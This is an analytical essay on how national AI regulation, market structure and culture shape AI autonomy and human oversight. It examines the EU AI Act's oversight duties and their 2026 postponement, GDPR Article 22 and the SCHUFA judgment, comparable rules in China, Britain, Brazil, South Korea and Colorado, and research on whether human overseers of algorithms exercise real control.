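# How national regulation and markets shape AI autonomy and human oversight

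## The question, its terms and the rival explanations

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now drive taxis, read medical scans, write software and place orders with suppliers, all tasks that until recently needed a person. Governments differ in how much of this they let a system do alone, and in what they require of the people who supervise it. Some have passed AI laws that bind companies, others rely on existing regulators or publish voluntary guidance, and most combine several of these. Companies differ as well, and a single firm may ship a product that acts freely in one country but needs a person's permission in another.

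Observers often attribute differences between countries in AI autonomy and oversight to national character, with Americans trusting markets, Chinese trusting the state and Europeans wanting rules. Testing that idea takes care because "autonomy" and "oversight" each cover several arrangements, and because law, commerce and culture tend to vary together across countries.

### Autonomy and human oversight

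Autonomy is how much an AI system decides and does without a person approving each step. Human oversight is a person's ability to understand, approve, correct or stop what the system does, before, during or after it acts.

Take a company that hands its supplier bills to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks of several steps by using software tools or other services. An invoice for €4,800 arrives for office chairs. The agent reads it, finds the matching purchase order, checks that the warehouse logged the delivery and enters the payment at the bank. The company can put a person into this process at different points:

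- **Approval before the action.** The agent prepares the transfer and waits until a clerk releases it.
- **Supervision during the action.** The agent sends the transfer itself while a clerk watches a live list of payments and can freeze any of them or switch the agent off.
- **Review after the action.** The agent pays, and at the end of the month an accountant checks a sample of payments, recovers what went wrong and changes the agent's instructions.

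Each arrangement can fail in a different way. A clerk who must approve three hundred payments a day soon stops reading them. Live supervision helps only if the person can react before the money leaves. The value of later review depends on whether anyone can undo the mistake, which is possible with an overpaid supplier but not with a car crash. A company will probably combine the three, for example by letting the agent pay anything under €500, requiring a signature above that and auditing everything. Autonomy therefore varies by step and by amount, and saying that a country "allows" AI agents means little without specifying which steps are covered.

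Oversight also has to work in practice. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, ask for both a person with the power to intervene and working controls that let that person halt the system, limit it, fix it or take it out of service. They add that an agent can change an outside system before anyone reviews the result, and that existing policy often does not deal directly with the questions this raises.

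In *Global AI Governance Overview*, Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) examined more than forty regulatory documents and found what they call a "human oversight paradox", in which the rules demand human control of systems meant to work without it. The conflict is genuine when a person must approve each action beforehand, since every approval takes away some autonomy. It mostly disappears under live supervision or later review, because the agent can pay every invoice by itself and a person can still stop it or reverse the payment.

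Two more terms describe the setting in which an agent operates. A regulatory regime is a jurisdiction's binding rules together with its regulators, enforcement, courts and liability law. For the invoice agent, that includes payment law, bookkeeping duties and the rules on who bears the loss when the agent pays a forged bill, so a country with no AI statute still has a regime. Market structure means who sells, who buys, who controls access to customers, and how firms earn money. For the invoice agent, it includes the bank that must open its systems before the agent can pay anything, and the software maker that charges per invoice and so earns more when the agent rarely stops to ask.

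### Bradford's three models

*Digital Empires* (Bradford, 2024), by the Columbia law professor Anu Bradford, is the best-known account of national differences. It describes the United States, China and the European Union as "digital empires", each of which governs the digital economy in its own way and exports its model. The American model is market-driven. It protects free speech, the free internet and the incentive to innovate, and reserves government intervention mainly for national security. China's model is state-driven. The government wants technological dominance, social harmony and control over what citizens communicate, and has used private technology companies to pursue these goals. The European model is rights-driven, and uses law to steer the digital economy in order to protect fundamental rights and a fair marketplace.

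Bradford traces the three models to "diverging economic theories, political ideologies, and cultural identities". Explaining them by culture alone therefore leaves out two of her causes, economic theory and political ideology.

The scheme is still widely used. Mok (2025), in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that it still matters because others continue to follow these powers' lead. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, a pair of blog posts from 2026, also starts from the scheme, but reports the scholar Wenlong Li's objection that such labels miss how mixed and changeable each regime is.

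Bradford's account of the regulatory models does not address how far an AI system should act alone, so any prediction about autonomy is an inference. The models also do not rank countries by how much autonomy they allow. A market-driven country should let firms choose the level of autonomy and leave oversight to customers, insurers and courts. A rights-driven country should require a person wherever a system's decision affects someone's rights, as in hiring or credit. But an invoice passing between two companies hardly affects fundamental rights, so the European model gives no obvious reason to make a clerk release the payment. The Chinese model is harder still to apply, because a government seeking technological leadership should welcome agents that act alone, unless its desire for control matters more in that case. The most one can infer is that Chinese oversight would serve the state's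 ability to intervene at least as much as the user's.

Bradford acknowledges that markets do not always win in the United States, that the Chinese state does not control everything, and that European users' rights do not always prevail. Her models describe what each government falls back on in a hard case. In *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation*, a review of her book, the legal scholar Aziz Huq (2025) replies that this caution makes her claim more plausible but harder to test, because she can grant any counterexample and still insist on the central tendency. He then compares the labels with what governments have done. Federal money and procurement helped build Silicon Valley, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised about $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, which is hard to reconcile with a government that leaves things to the market. The early European treaties centred on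 economic integration and did not mention individual rights. Huq finds the Chinese model the most convincing of the three, because the party-state's use of digital tools for political control over a whole population is distinctive and continues practices much older than the internet. But even for China, he cites research by Mark Jia, who argues that the country's privacy law was a response to public anger about the abuse of data.

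Huq concludes that "market-driven" and "rights-driven" are too "baggy" to explain much, and that interests often explain policy better than ideas do. His evidence concerns privacy, platforms, chips and surveillance, so it weakens the case for these labels in general but leaves open whether they might still help explain AI autonomy.

In 2023, Bradford's *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire* also forecast that the market-driven model would keep losing ground, both in America and abroad. At the federal level, the opposite happened. Prabhakar and colleagues record that in January 2025 the new administration revoked its predecessor's main executive order on AI safety and ordered a plan for removing barriers to AI development. Bradford's label "market-driven" has therefore held up better than the forecast. State legislatures complicate the picture, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center's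 *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* suggests that California, New York and Illinois may well end up shaping national policy.

### Four explanations

Suppose that AI agents that process invoices stop for approval far more often in one country than in another. The most obvious explanation is law. If one country requires a named employee to release every payment above €1,000, agents there will stop before making those payments while agents elsewhere continue. Liability can have the same effect without any rule about AI, because a company that must bear the loss from every mistaken payment will keep a clerk involved, but may not if its bank refunds mistakes. If regulation is the cause, agents' behaviour should vary with the rules and the likelihood of enforcement, and agents in countries with similar rules should behave similarly whatever those countries' traditions.

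The cause might instead be market structure. A seller who charges per invoice gains from an agent that rarely stops. A bank with its own payment agent gains from shutting out a rival's agent, and if it does, its customers will see little autonomy even if the law permits a great deal. If market structure is the cause, autonomy should follow prices, competition and control of access. Market structure can also produce differences that look national. Huq cites Peter Hall and David Soskice, who distinguished economies where firms coordinate mainly through hierarchies and competitive markets from economies where they depend more on non-market relationships. A company that has bought from the same suppliers for thirty years can fix a wrong payment with a phone call. That makes later review easier and prior approval less necessary, which an observer might mistake for the effect of a trusting culture.

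According to the cultural explanation, national differences come from widely shared values about control, authority or machines. Unlike its rivals, it predicts that people in different countries will behave differently even under the same rules and competition. Managers in one country would insist on releasing payments by hand although nobody requires it, and people there would be just as reluctant to give up control in cars and clinics. The usual evidence is survey averages, but attitudes in a survey are only indirect evidence of how people set up a payment system.

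In a looser version of the cultural explanation, culture works through law, because a public that prizes control elects legislators who then require it. The second University of Turku post makes roughly this argument, tracing the EU's framework to the EU's commitment to fundamental rights. This version is much harder to test, since the regulatory and cultural explanations then both predict strict law and cautious firms. Testing it would require studying how the law came about, and values are only one possible origin. For example, The Regulatory Review's *The Paradoxes of the European Union’s AI Regulation* reports the argument that the European Commission relied on regulation as a substitute for investment because it had little fiscal capacity to fund innovation on a large scale.

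Finally, the countries may be at different stages of adoption, or the comparison may mix different kinds of work. A company that has just installed an invoice agent approves every payment, and after six months without errors it raises the amount the agent can pay without approval. If the stage of adoption explains the national differences, late adopters should go through the same sequence as early adopters, and the differences should shrink over time. If the sector explains them, oversight depends on how serious a mistake would be and whether anyone can reverse it, so the oversight of invoice agents should be more similar across countries than the oversight of invoice agents and medical systems within one country.

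These explanations can all be partly true. They do come apart under the right comparison.

### Comparisons that can tell them apart

A researcher can follow one firm through several countries, compare sectors within one country, or study the same activity before and after a rule changes. Each design holds fixed something that varies in an ordinary comparison of countries, and the expected results differ from one explanation to another.

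| Explanation | One firm in several countries | One country across sectors | Before and after a rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | The product differs where the rules differ | Autonomy follows each sector's rules | A visible shift around the date of the change |
| Market structure | The product differs where rivals, customers or gatekeepers differ | Autonomy follows who earns and who controls access | Little shift, unless the rule alters earnings or access |
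| Culture | Use differs even where rules and competition match | The same caution appears in most sectors | Little shift, because habits persist |
| Stage or sector | Newer markets resemble older ones at the same age | Sectors differ more than countries do | Steady drift, with no break at the date |

Following one firm across countries keeps the engineering and the company's own habits constant. If a software maker sells the same invoice agent in Germany and Japan, and only the German version has a compulsory approval screen, the company's habits cannot explain the difference. It is harder to interpret a case where the two versions are the same. GW Regulatory Studies Center notes that many developers of the most capable models are likely to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. One jurisdiction's rule would then shape the product everywhere, and a researcher who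 saw no variation might wrongly conclude that regulation has no effect. Huq, by contrast, says that firms find it increasingly easy to split products by location, and that many already sell different versions in China. Researchers therefore have to establish which approach a firm has taken before drawing conclusions from the comparison.

Comparing sectors within one country holds national culture roughly constant. The United States suits this comparison because it regulates by field. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) notes that the Food and Drug Administration handles AI in medical devices, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration handles the safety of autonomous vehicles. If the same public has wide AI autonomy in one field and almost none in another, a general national attitude to machines cannot explain the difference. The weakness of this method is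 that sectors differ in danger and reversibility as well as in law, so a surgeon and an accounts clerk would face different rules in any country.

Comparing a country before and after a rule takes effect comes closest to an experiment, since a population's values hardly change in the month when the rule takes effect. AI itself does change, though, so the comparison also needs a similar country without the rule. Suppose agents in one country pay 40% of invoices without approval before a new approval rule takes effect and 45% a year later. If the share in the other country rose from 40% to 70% over the same year, the rule probably held autonomy back by 25 percentage points. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate, and it assumes that the shares in both countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Firms can bias the estimate by adjusting early, as soon as a legislature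 publishes a draft. In the American reversal of January 2025, policy changed while the culture stayed the same, but the case is weak for private firms because much of the revoked order consisted of instructions to federal agencies.

### What comparisons of legal texts miss

Much of the published work uses none of these designs and instead compares legal documents. This is useful for learning what governments have written down, but it has serious faults as evidence about autonomy in practice, some of them basic.

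One mistake is to treat a draft as the law. Du (2025), in *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, a doctoral dissertation, compares the EU, the United States, China and the IEEE, an engineers' association that writes technical standards. Du repeatedly gives the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act as 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. That figure comes from the European Commission's 2021 proposal; the law that entered into force in August 2024, seven months before the date on the dissertation, sets 7%. Du also lists the 2021 proposal as "binding legislation", alongside American bills that Congress had not passed, such as the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022. The wrong figure matters mainly because it shows that Du was working from the 2021 draft, which lacked the final law's chapter on general-purpose AI models. Al-Maamari also calls the Act "proposed" while giving 1 August 2024 as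 its effective date.

Another problem with Du's dissertation is that it counts how often documents mention each kind of instrument, which cannot show whether a duty binds anyone. Binding legislation makes up 37.9% of the mentions of regulatory approaches in the Chinese material, but a single enforceable sentence may matter more than fifty mentions. Du also selected sources available in English, an awkward restriction for a study of China. Al-Maamari concedes a similar difficulty with translation, and adds that the rules change quickly and that the choice of cases depended partly on what information was public.

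Even with the right legal text, it may be unclear who must comply. Al-Maamari cites an appliedAI Institute for Europe study of more than 100 AI systems. The study classed 18% as high-risk, meaning subject to the AI Act's strictest duties short of a ban, and 42% as low-risk. The classification of the other 40% was unclear.

Enforcement also affects what companies do. Huq reports that five years after the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, took effect, national authorities had left some 85% of complaints undecided, although someone who read only the law would expect Europeans to get prompt redress. He takes the number from noyb, a campaign group that brings such complaints itself, so it may not hold for ordinary ones. Still, a gap close to that size would make the statute a poor guide to company behavior. Reading only the law can also understate the pressure on firms,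 as when they follow voluntary guidance closely because a regulator they deal with every week expects it.

The choice of countries is also a problem. Huq complains that writing on digital regulation leaves out Africa, Latin America and most of Asia, although Singapore published a governance framework for AI in January 2019 and India passed an ambitious data protection law in 2023. These omissions raise a question of fairness, but they also make the rival explanations hard to test. The United States, China and the EU differ in law, industry, political system and culture, so with only three cases, almost any of those differences could explain the pattern.

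Prabhakar and colleagues make the most careful attempt so far to improve how countries are compared using policy documents. They compare China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and add the EU as a supranational body, describing policy as it stood on 15 August 2026. An evaluator fixes the full set of a country's official instruments at a cutoff date, which should prevent the scoring of superseded drafts, then marks each detailed question from 1 to 5 and cites the supporting provision. A 1 means that a proper search found nothing. If the search could not settle the matter, the evaluator marks the item "not scorable", so a government does not lose points just because its policy is hard to determine. The evaluator marks legal force separately from how detailed a rule is. On the main AI instruments alone, the EU and South Korean statutes earn 5 for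 legal force and Singapore's detailed but voluntary framework earns 2. Even that mark needs care, because Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is a statute but contains no fines for private companies.

Prabhakar and colleagues state most of the study's limits themselves. They chose the eight jurisdictions to cover different capacities and styles of government, and say the set is "not a representative sample". It can therefore show that a combination of rules exists, but not how common it is. They have not yet published complete scores for any country. By default, the method leaves out state and provincial law, although many of the binding rules in the United States are state laws. It covers only what policy provides on paper, not enforcement or results.

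A country's overall score would also be a poor measure of human oversight, which is one of 25 criteria and makes up 4% of the score under the default weights. A country that went from having no provision on oversight to a fully specified one would gain 0.16 points on the five-point scale.

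## European duties of human oversight, their postponement and their imitation abroad

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight of high-risk AI systems between the provider and the deployer. The provider, which develops the system and sells it under its own name, must build it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, which uses the system in its work, must assign people to oversee it. When a bank buys software that scores loan applicants, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

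Both duties were to cover credit scoring from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them to December 2027. An older European right, which protects people from decisions that a computer makes alone, still applies. Several other countries have similar rights, and some have since weakened them.

### Articles 14 and 26

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the provision as it stood on 27 July 2026, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively for as long as it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. The amount of oversight needed depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, so software that sorts loan files for a clerk to read should need less than software that sends out refusals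 by itself. The provider can build safeguards into the product where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

The provider must also enable the overseer to understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to notice when it malfunctions, and to interpret its output correctly. She has to be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without questioning it. She must be free to leave the system unused, to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it safely with a stop button or something similar. In the loan software, this could mean a screen that shows which facts lowered a score, an alert when an applicant is unlike anyone in the training data, and a control that sends the file to manual assessment.

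The law requires all these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Providers therefore don't have to explain every detail of a model that nobody fully understands, but a lot is left to be settled by technical standards and regulators. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, has written a paragraph-by-paragraph guide to the article.

Article 14 requires prior human approval only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have each confirmed it. The Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both to come from the same organisation and one to be the person operating the system. A wide exception removes the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum wherever EU or national law treats it as disproportionate,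 although a false match in these fields can lead to someone being detained.

In all other cases, live supervision and later reversal are enough. A bank may let its software refuse loans as long as a competent person can monitor it, stop it and overturn its decisions. The "human oversight paradox" that Kyrychenko and colleagues describe is therefore milder under this article than its name suggests.

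The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they find that it may present a risk, report serious incidents and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them. Deployers must also tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

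"Authority" is probably the most demanding requirement here, because a clerk who needs a manager's permission for each override does not have it. But the deployer is still free to organise its own resources, and the article sets no minimum time per case and no maximum number of cases per overseer. A bank could give one well-trained employee ten thousand decisions a day and argue that it had complied. Smaller firms may not even record who oversees what, which a practitioner writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists among the typical gaps of small deployers.

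The overseer also works for the deployer. Neither article entitles a rejected applicant to ask her to intervene, so any right to human intervention has to come from other law.

### Who asked for the delay, and what they got

The amending law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. For the uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, among them hiring, education, credit and policing, it moved the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside regulated products such as toys and medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, which the law firm Cooley counts as a delay of twelve months. (Cars have their own approval rules.)

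Even after those dates, the duties will reach existing systems slowly. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a listed system already on the market before the deadline is covered only if someone substantially modifies it later, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A lender that installs scoring software in November 2027 and leaves its design unchanged could keep using it without the controls that Article 14 describes, which gives providers a reason to launch early.

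European industry had asked for a longer pause. *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the heads of more than 40 companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, signed a letter in July 2025 requesting a "two-year clock-stop" on both the high-risk duties and the duties on general-purpose models. *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (The Star, 2025) adds Airbus, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz to the signatories, who argued that complex rules endangered both European AI companies and the ability of other industries to use AI at scale. Until then, mainly large American technology companies had lobbied against the Act, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*.

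MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the Commission had said in June 2025 that it was open to a pause if compliance tools came late. The Commission did not offer a general grace period in response to the letter, but it proposed the delay that November.

The official reason for the postponement was that the technical standards and national authorities needed to apply the rules were not ready. Standards bodies had not finished the standards, which translate a phrase such as "effectively overseen" into design features that an assessor can test. In Armangau's *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, the head of TIC Council, which represents the firms that assess compliance, says that many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming an authority, and that without those authorities no assessor could receive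 official recognition.

The pattern of delays mostly supports this explanation. The companies asked for a two-year delay to two sets of duties. They got sixteen months for the listed high-risk uses and twelve for products, but the rules for general-purpose models kept to their timetable, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms. If lobbying alone had decided the delays, the model rules should have been postponed as well, since they mattered at least as much to Mistral.

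Missing standards explain only some of these changes. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), the Commission first proposed that the high-risk duties start a set period after the standards became available, and no later than 2 December 2027 for listed uses. Parliament and the member states instead fixed the start at that latest date, so companies keep the full delay even if the standards arrive early. The regulation also weakened a duty unrelated to standards. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. They must now take measures to support that understanding but need not guarantee any particular level. The stated reason is the burden on smaller firms. The EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, which carries the member states' statement on the adoption, presents the whole law as a step towards a more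 competitive Europe.

Armangau reports that the consumer organisation BEUC calls the proposal deregulation for the benefit of Big Tech, while the technology lobby CCIA asks for bolder changes. The legislators rejected one of the Commission's proposed relaxations, which would have ended registration for systems whose providers judge them exempt from the high-risk rules. They also added a ban on AI systems that make intimate images of real people without consent.

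Commercial pressure thus affected the calendar and some of the surrounding duties, but the text of Article 14 did not change. European attitudes to human control are unlikely to have changed much between August 2024, when the Act entered into force, and July 2026, so they do not explain the delay well, though they may help explain why the article survived. Because of the delay, Article 14 will not apply to hiring or credit software until December 2027. If European software of this kind stops for a human more often than American software does before then, Article 14 cannot be the legal cause, except where firms have prepared early.

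### The right against solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the GDPR's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

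A company may still automate such a decision if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Where it relies on a law, that law must provide suitable safeguards. European rules therefore usually allow a machine to decide first, as long as a human is available afterwards.

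The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered how far this reaches in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German agency that sells credit scores. It gave a lender negative information about a woman whom the court calls OQ, and the lender turned her down. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it gave her the score and a broad account of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions itself, because its customers decided whether to lend.

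If that argument had succeeded, the agency would have owed OQ no explanation because it took no decision, and the lender could not have given her one because lenders generally do not know how a score is calculated.

The court split Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. Nobody disputed that a computer alone produced the score. To establish the effect, the court relied on the German judges' finding that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. It then read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the score whenever a lender "draws strongly" on it. It said a narrower reading would let companies avoid the article by dividing the work between them.

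The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if the affected person never complains.

Whether a credit score counts as a decision depends on how lenders use it. A 2023 analysis in Verfassungsblog points out that the score counted as one because of the factual finding that lenders almost automatically refused applicants with poor scores. If loan officers regularly overruled poor scores, the same score might fall outside the article. The dispute went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which had to determine whether German law contained a valid exception for scoring, according to the National Law Review.

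This right is also under commercial pressure. Authorities have tended to interpret "necessary for a contract" narrowly, asking whether a human could have made the decision. In November 2025 the Commission proposed, in a separate bill on data law, that automation could count as necessary even if a human could have made the decision. The bill was still in Parliament when legislators agreed to delay the AI rules in May 2026, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

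### Similar rules in China, Britain, Brazil, South Korea and Colorado

A legal transplant is a rule that one jurisdiction copies or adapts from another. Similar wording shows which parts of a rule different governments keep, but it does not prove copying.

China's closest equivalent to Article 22 is Article 24 of the National People's Congress's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). When an automated decision may significantly affect someone's rights and interests, that person can ask the company to explain it and can refuse to have the company decide by automated means alone. (The article concerns decisions about people; a separate Chinese policy of 2026 deals with AI agents.)

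The threshold is much like the European one. The main difference is that Article 22 binds a company before anyone objects, while Article 24 gives individuals a right that they must use. The Chinese article goes further in allowing no exceptions for contracts or consent, so on paper a Chinese borrower can refuse automation in cases where a European lender may go ahead. It also contains the right to an explanation, whereas Europeans rely on a separate article of the GDPR that entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved. But Article 24 does not mention contesting the result or obtaining human intervention. The natural reading is that a person must decide if a borrower refuses the automated decision, though the article does not state this or set a deadline.

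Unlike Article 22, Article 24 also bars companies from using automated decisions to charge people unreasonably different prices. This fits the argument that the Chinese law responded to public anger over data abuse. The wording of the two provisions alone gives little support to a contrast between a rights-driven Europe and a state-driven China.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but on 5 February 2026 section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles and removed the general prohibition. Companies may now take significant decisions by machine on almost any lawful ground, though tight limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must inform people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes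 this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". According to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, the government considered the old rules too complex and wanted to encourage innovation and business efficiency.

The British law also defines a "solely automated" decision, a term the European article leaves to interpretation, as one taken with "no meaningful human involvement". Ministers can specify by regulation whether a certain kind of involvement counts as meaningful, so the reach of the safeguards may change without a new Act.

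Brazil's data protection law of 2018 lets people request a review of solely automated decisions that affect their interests, including decisions about their credit profile, but it does not require a human to carry out the review. Congress passed a clause in 2019 that would have required this, and President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it. According to Mayer Brown (2019), the reasons given were that the clause would harm the business models of companies, notably startups, and interfere with how lenders analyse risk, which would reduce the supply of credit and affect inflation and monetary policy. The central bank, the ministries of the economy and of science, and the comptroller general's office supported the veto.

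Serpro's *Congresso aprecia veto sobre revisão de decisões automatizadas* (2019) records that Brazil's Congress rejected five of the nine vetoes to the same law but upheld the veto on human review on 2 October 2019. Another machine may therefore review an automated decision. Lawmakers defied the president on other parts of the data protection law, which suggests that the argument about credit carried some weight. A broader AI bill with tiers of risk passed the Senate in December 2024 (Brasil de Fato, 2024) but was still awaiting the lower house in late May 2026 (Jornal Empresas & Negócios, 2026).

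South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, resembles the EU AI Act more than the GDPR. It requires businesses behind "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring and loan screening, to have people manage and supervise those systems. The businesses must also plan for managing risks, explaining results and protecting users. The penalties are much lower than the EU's. A Korean company that ignores an order to correct a breach faces a fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has promised at least a year without fines. The EU ceiling for breaches of the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Since 2024, Korean data protection law has also let people refuse fully automated decisions, unless the decision rests on consent, a contract or a statute.

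Colorado changed course most abruptly. In 2024 it became the first American state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI, with categories similar to those of the EU Act. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations. The law's start was postponed from February to 30 June 2026, and the law was challenged in federal court, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Polis replaced it before it took effect, signing SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* lists the requirements that were dropped, including a general duty of care and annual impact assessments. Duties to disclose and keep records remain, and only the state's attorney general can enforce them, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

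Colorado's replacement law still lets people ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration" of a decision, as CFO Dive reports, although a company normally has 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general may sue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) gives the law's starting date as 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI delays it.

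Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the retreat to worries about overregulation, and cites the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the European delay as signs of the same concern. But the European delay can hardly have caused the change, because EU negotiators agreed to it only about a week before Polis signed the Colorado law.

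In these cases, governments with quite different traditions gave much the same economic reasons for loosening the rules. Brazilian officials worried about startups and credit, British officials about innovation and efficiency, and European officials about the cost of compliance. Official reasons may conceal others, but the similarity fits an explanation based on commercial interests better than one based on national values. The results still differed, since Britain and Colorado loosened their rules but kept a human at the end of the process, while Brazil did not.

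### One refused loan

Suppose someone applies online for a €10,000 loan. A model scores the application, and the lender's website refuses it within seconds, without any employee seeing it. The applicant wants a person to review the application.

| Place | Can the applicant demand a human? | When, and with what else |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | After the refusal; the lender also needs one of the three legal grounds before it automates |
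| UK | Yes | After the refusal; the lender must inform the applicant about the decision |
| China | Indirectly, by refusing a purely automated decision | The law sets no time; the applicant can also ask for an explanation |
| Brazil | No | A review on request, which another machine may carry out |
| US, federal law | No | Specific reasons on request or with the refusal, which normally comes within 30 days |
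| Colorado | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | After the decision |

Britain's relaxation makes less difference to this applicant than one would expect from the debate about it. A European lender can often argue that its automated check is necessary for the contract, or ask for consent, and the applicant then has nearly the same rights as in Britain. Unlike a British applicant, the European applicant can also challenge the automation itself.

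The American rule comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1974 law against discrimination in lending. It requires lenders to tell applicants why they were refused, and a separate credit-reporting law lets people dispute errors in their files. An applicant who learns that the reason was "income too low" can send better evidence, which may be more useful than a phone call with an employee who has no power to change the decision. Applicants in Brazil can also ask for the criteria behind a decision. The company may withhold trade secrets, but lgpd-brazil.info's *Right to Review Decisions Based on Automated Processing of Personal Data* shows that the regulator may then carry out an audit.

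Suppose the lender now hires someone to click "confirm" on each refusal, at five seconds a file. The European, British, Chinese and Brazilian rules all concern decisions made solely by automated means, so the applicant loses their protection if the click counts as human involvement. Colorado's law covers technology that "materially influences" a decision, so a quick click would not take the loan outside it. Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows AI Law and Shifts Oversight to Decision-Level Disclosure* lists lending among the areas the law covers. The SCHUFA judgment brings European law some way in the same direction, since Article 22 binds the scoring agency when a lender almost always follows its score.

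Elsewhere, the rule gives firms a reason to employ a human who does very little. European data protection authorities recognized this problem early. Their 2018 guidelines exclude token gestures and require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. The British definition has the same purpose. Applying either standard requires someone to find out what the reviewer does inside the company during those five seconds.

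### Whether the overseer has real control

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms in government, made the best-known case against such duties in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some required that officials keep their discretion, and some required "meaningful" human input. Green compared these requirements with research on how people use algorithmic advice and concluded that people mostly cannot meet them. They follow bad advice, and when they override the algorithm, they are often wrong to do so. His more damaging conclusion is that an oversight rule can make a faulty system look safe, so that an agency adopts a tool it should have rejected and can then blame the employee who failed to catch the error.

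Later experiments largely support the first conclusion. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision tasks. But adding the AI helped where people alone outperformed it, while adding people made the result worse where the AI was better. An overseer is therefore most likely to improve on a system that is weaker than she is, a condition that becomes harder to meet as AI systems improve.

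These averages measure accuracy, but Article 14 also aims to protect rights. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's research centre, reports an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system that discriminated and others from one designed to be fair, and both groups were equally likely to follow it. Human oversight did not prevent the discrimination that the law expects it to prevent, in a use that the AI Act classes as high-risk. However, the participants lacked the training and tools that Articles 14 and 26 require, so the study shows what happens when a firm simply assigns a person to oversee the system.

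Enforcement has been somewhat more encouraging. In April 2023 the Amsterdam court of appeal ruled on a case in which Uber had shut drivers out of its app on suspicion of fraud. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had believed it, but the appeal judges found that the human role was hardly more than symbolic and applied Article 22. A month later, Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 after it refused to tell a customer the specific reasons its algorithm had rejected his credit card application. He had a good credit score and a high regular income.

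So courts and regulators can recognise nominal oversight when a case reaches them. But the Uber drivers had the support of a union and a campaign group, which few rejected borrowers have. The Berlin fine also punished the missing explanation, and a regulator can verify an explanation more easily than how closely someone paid attention. Article 14 has no enforcement record because the duty does not yet apply.

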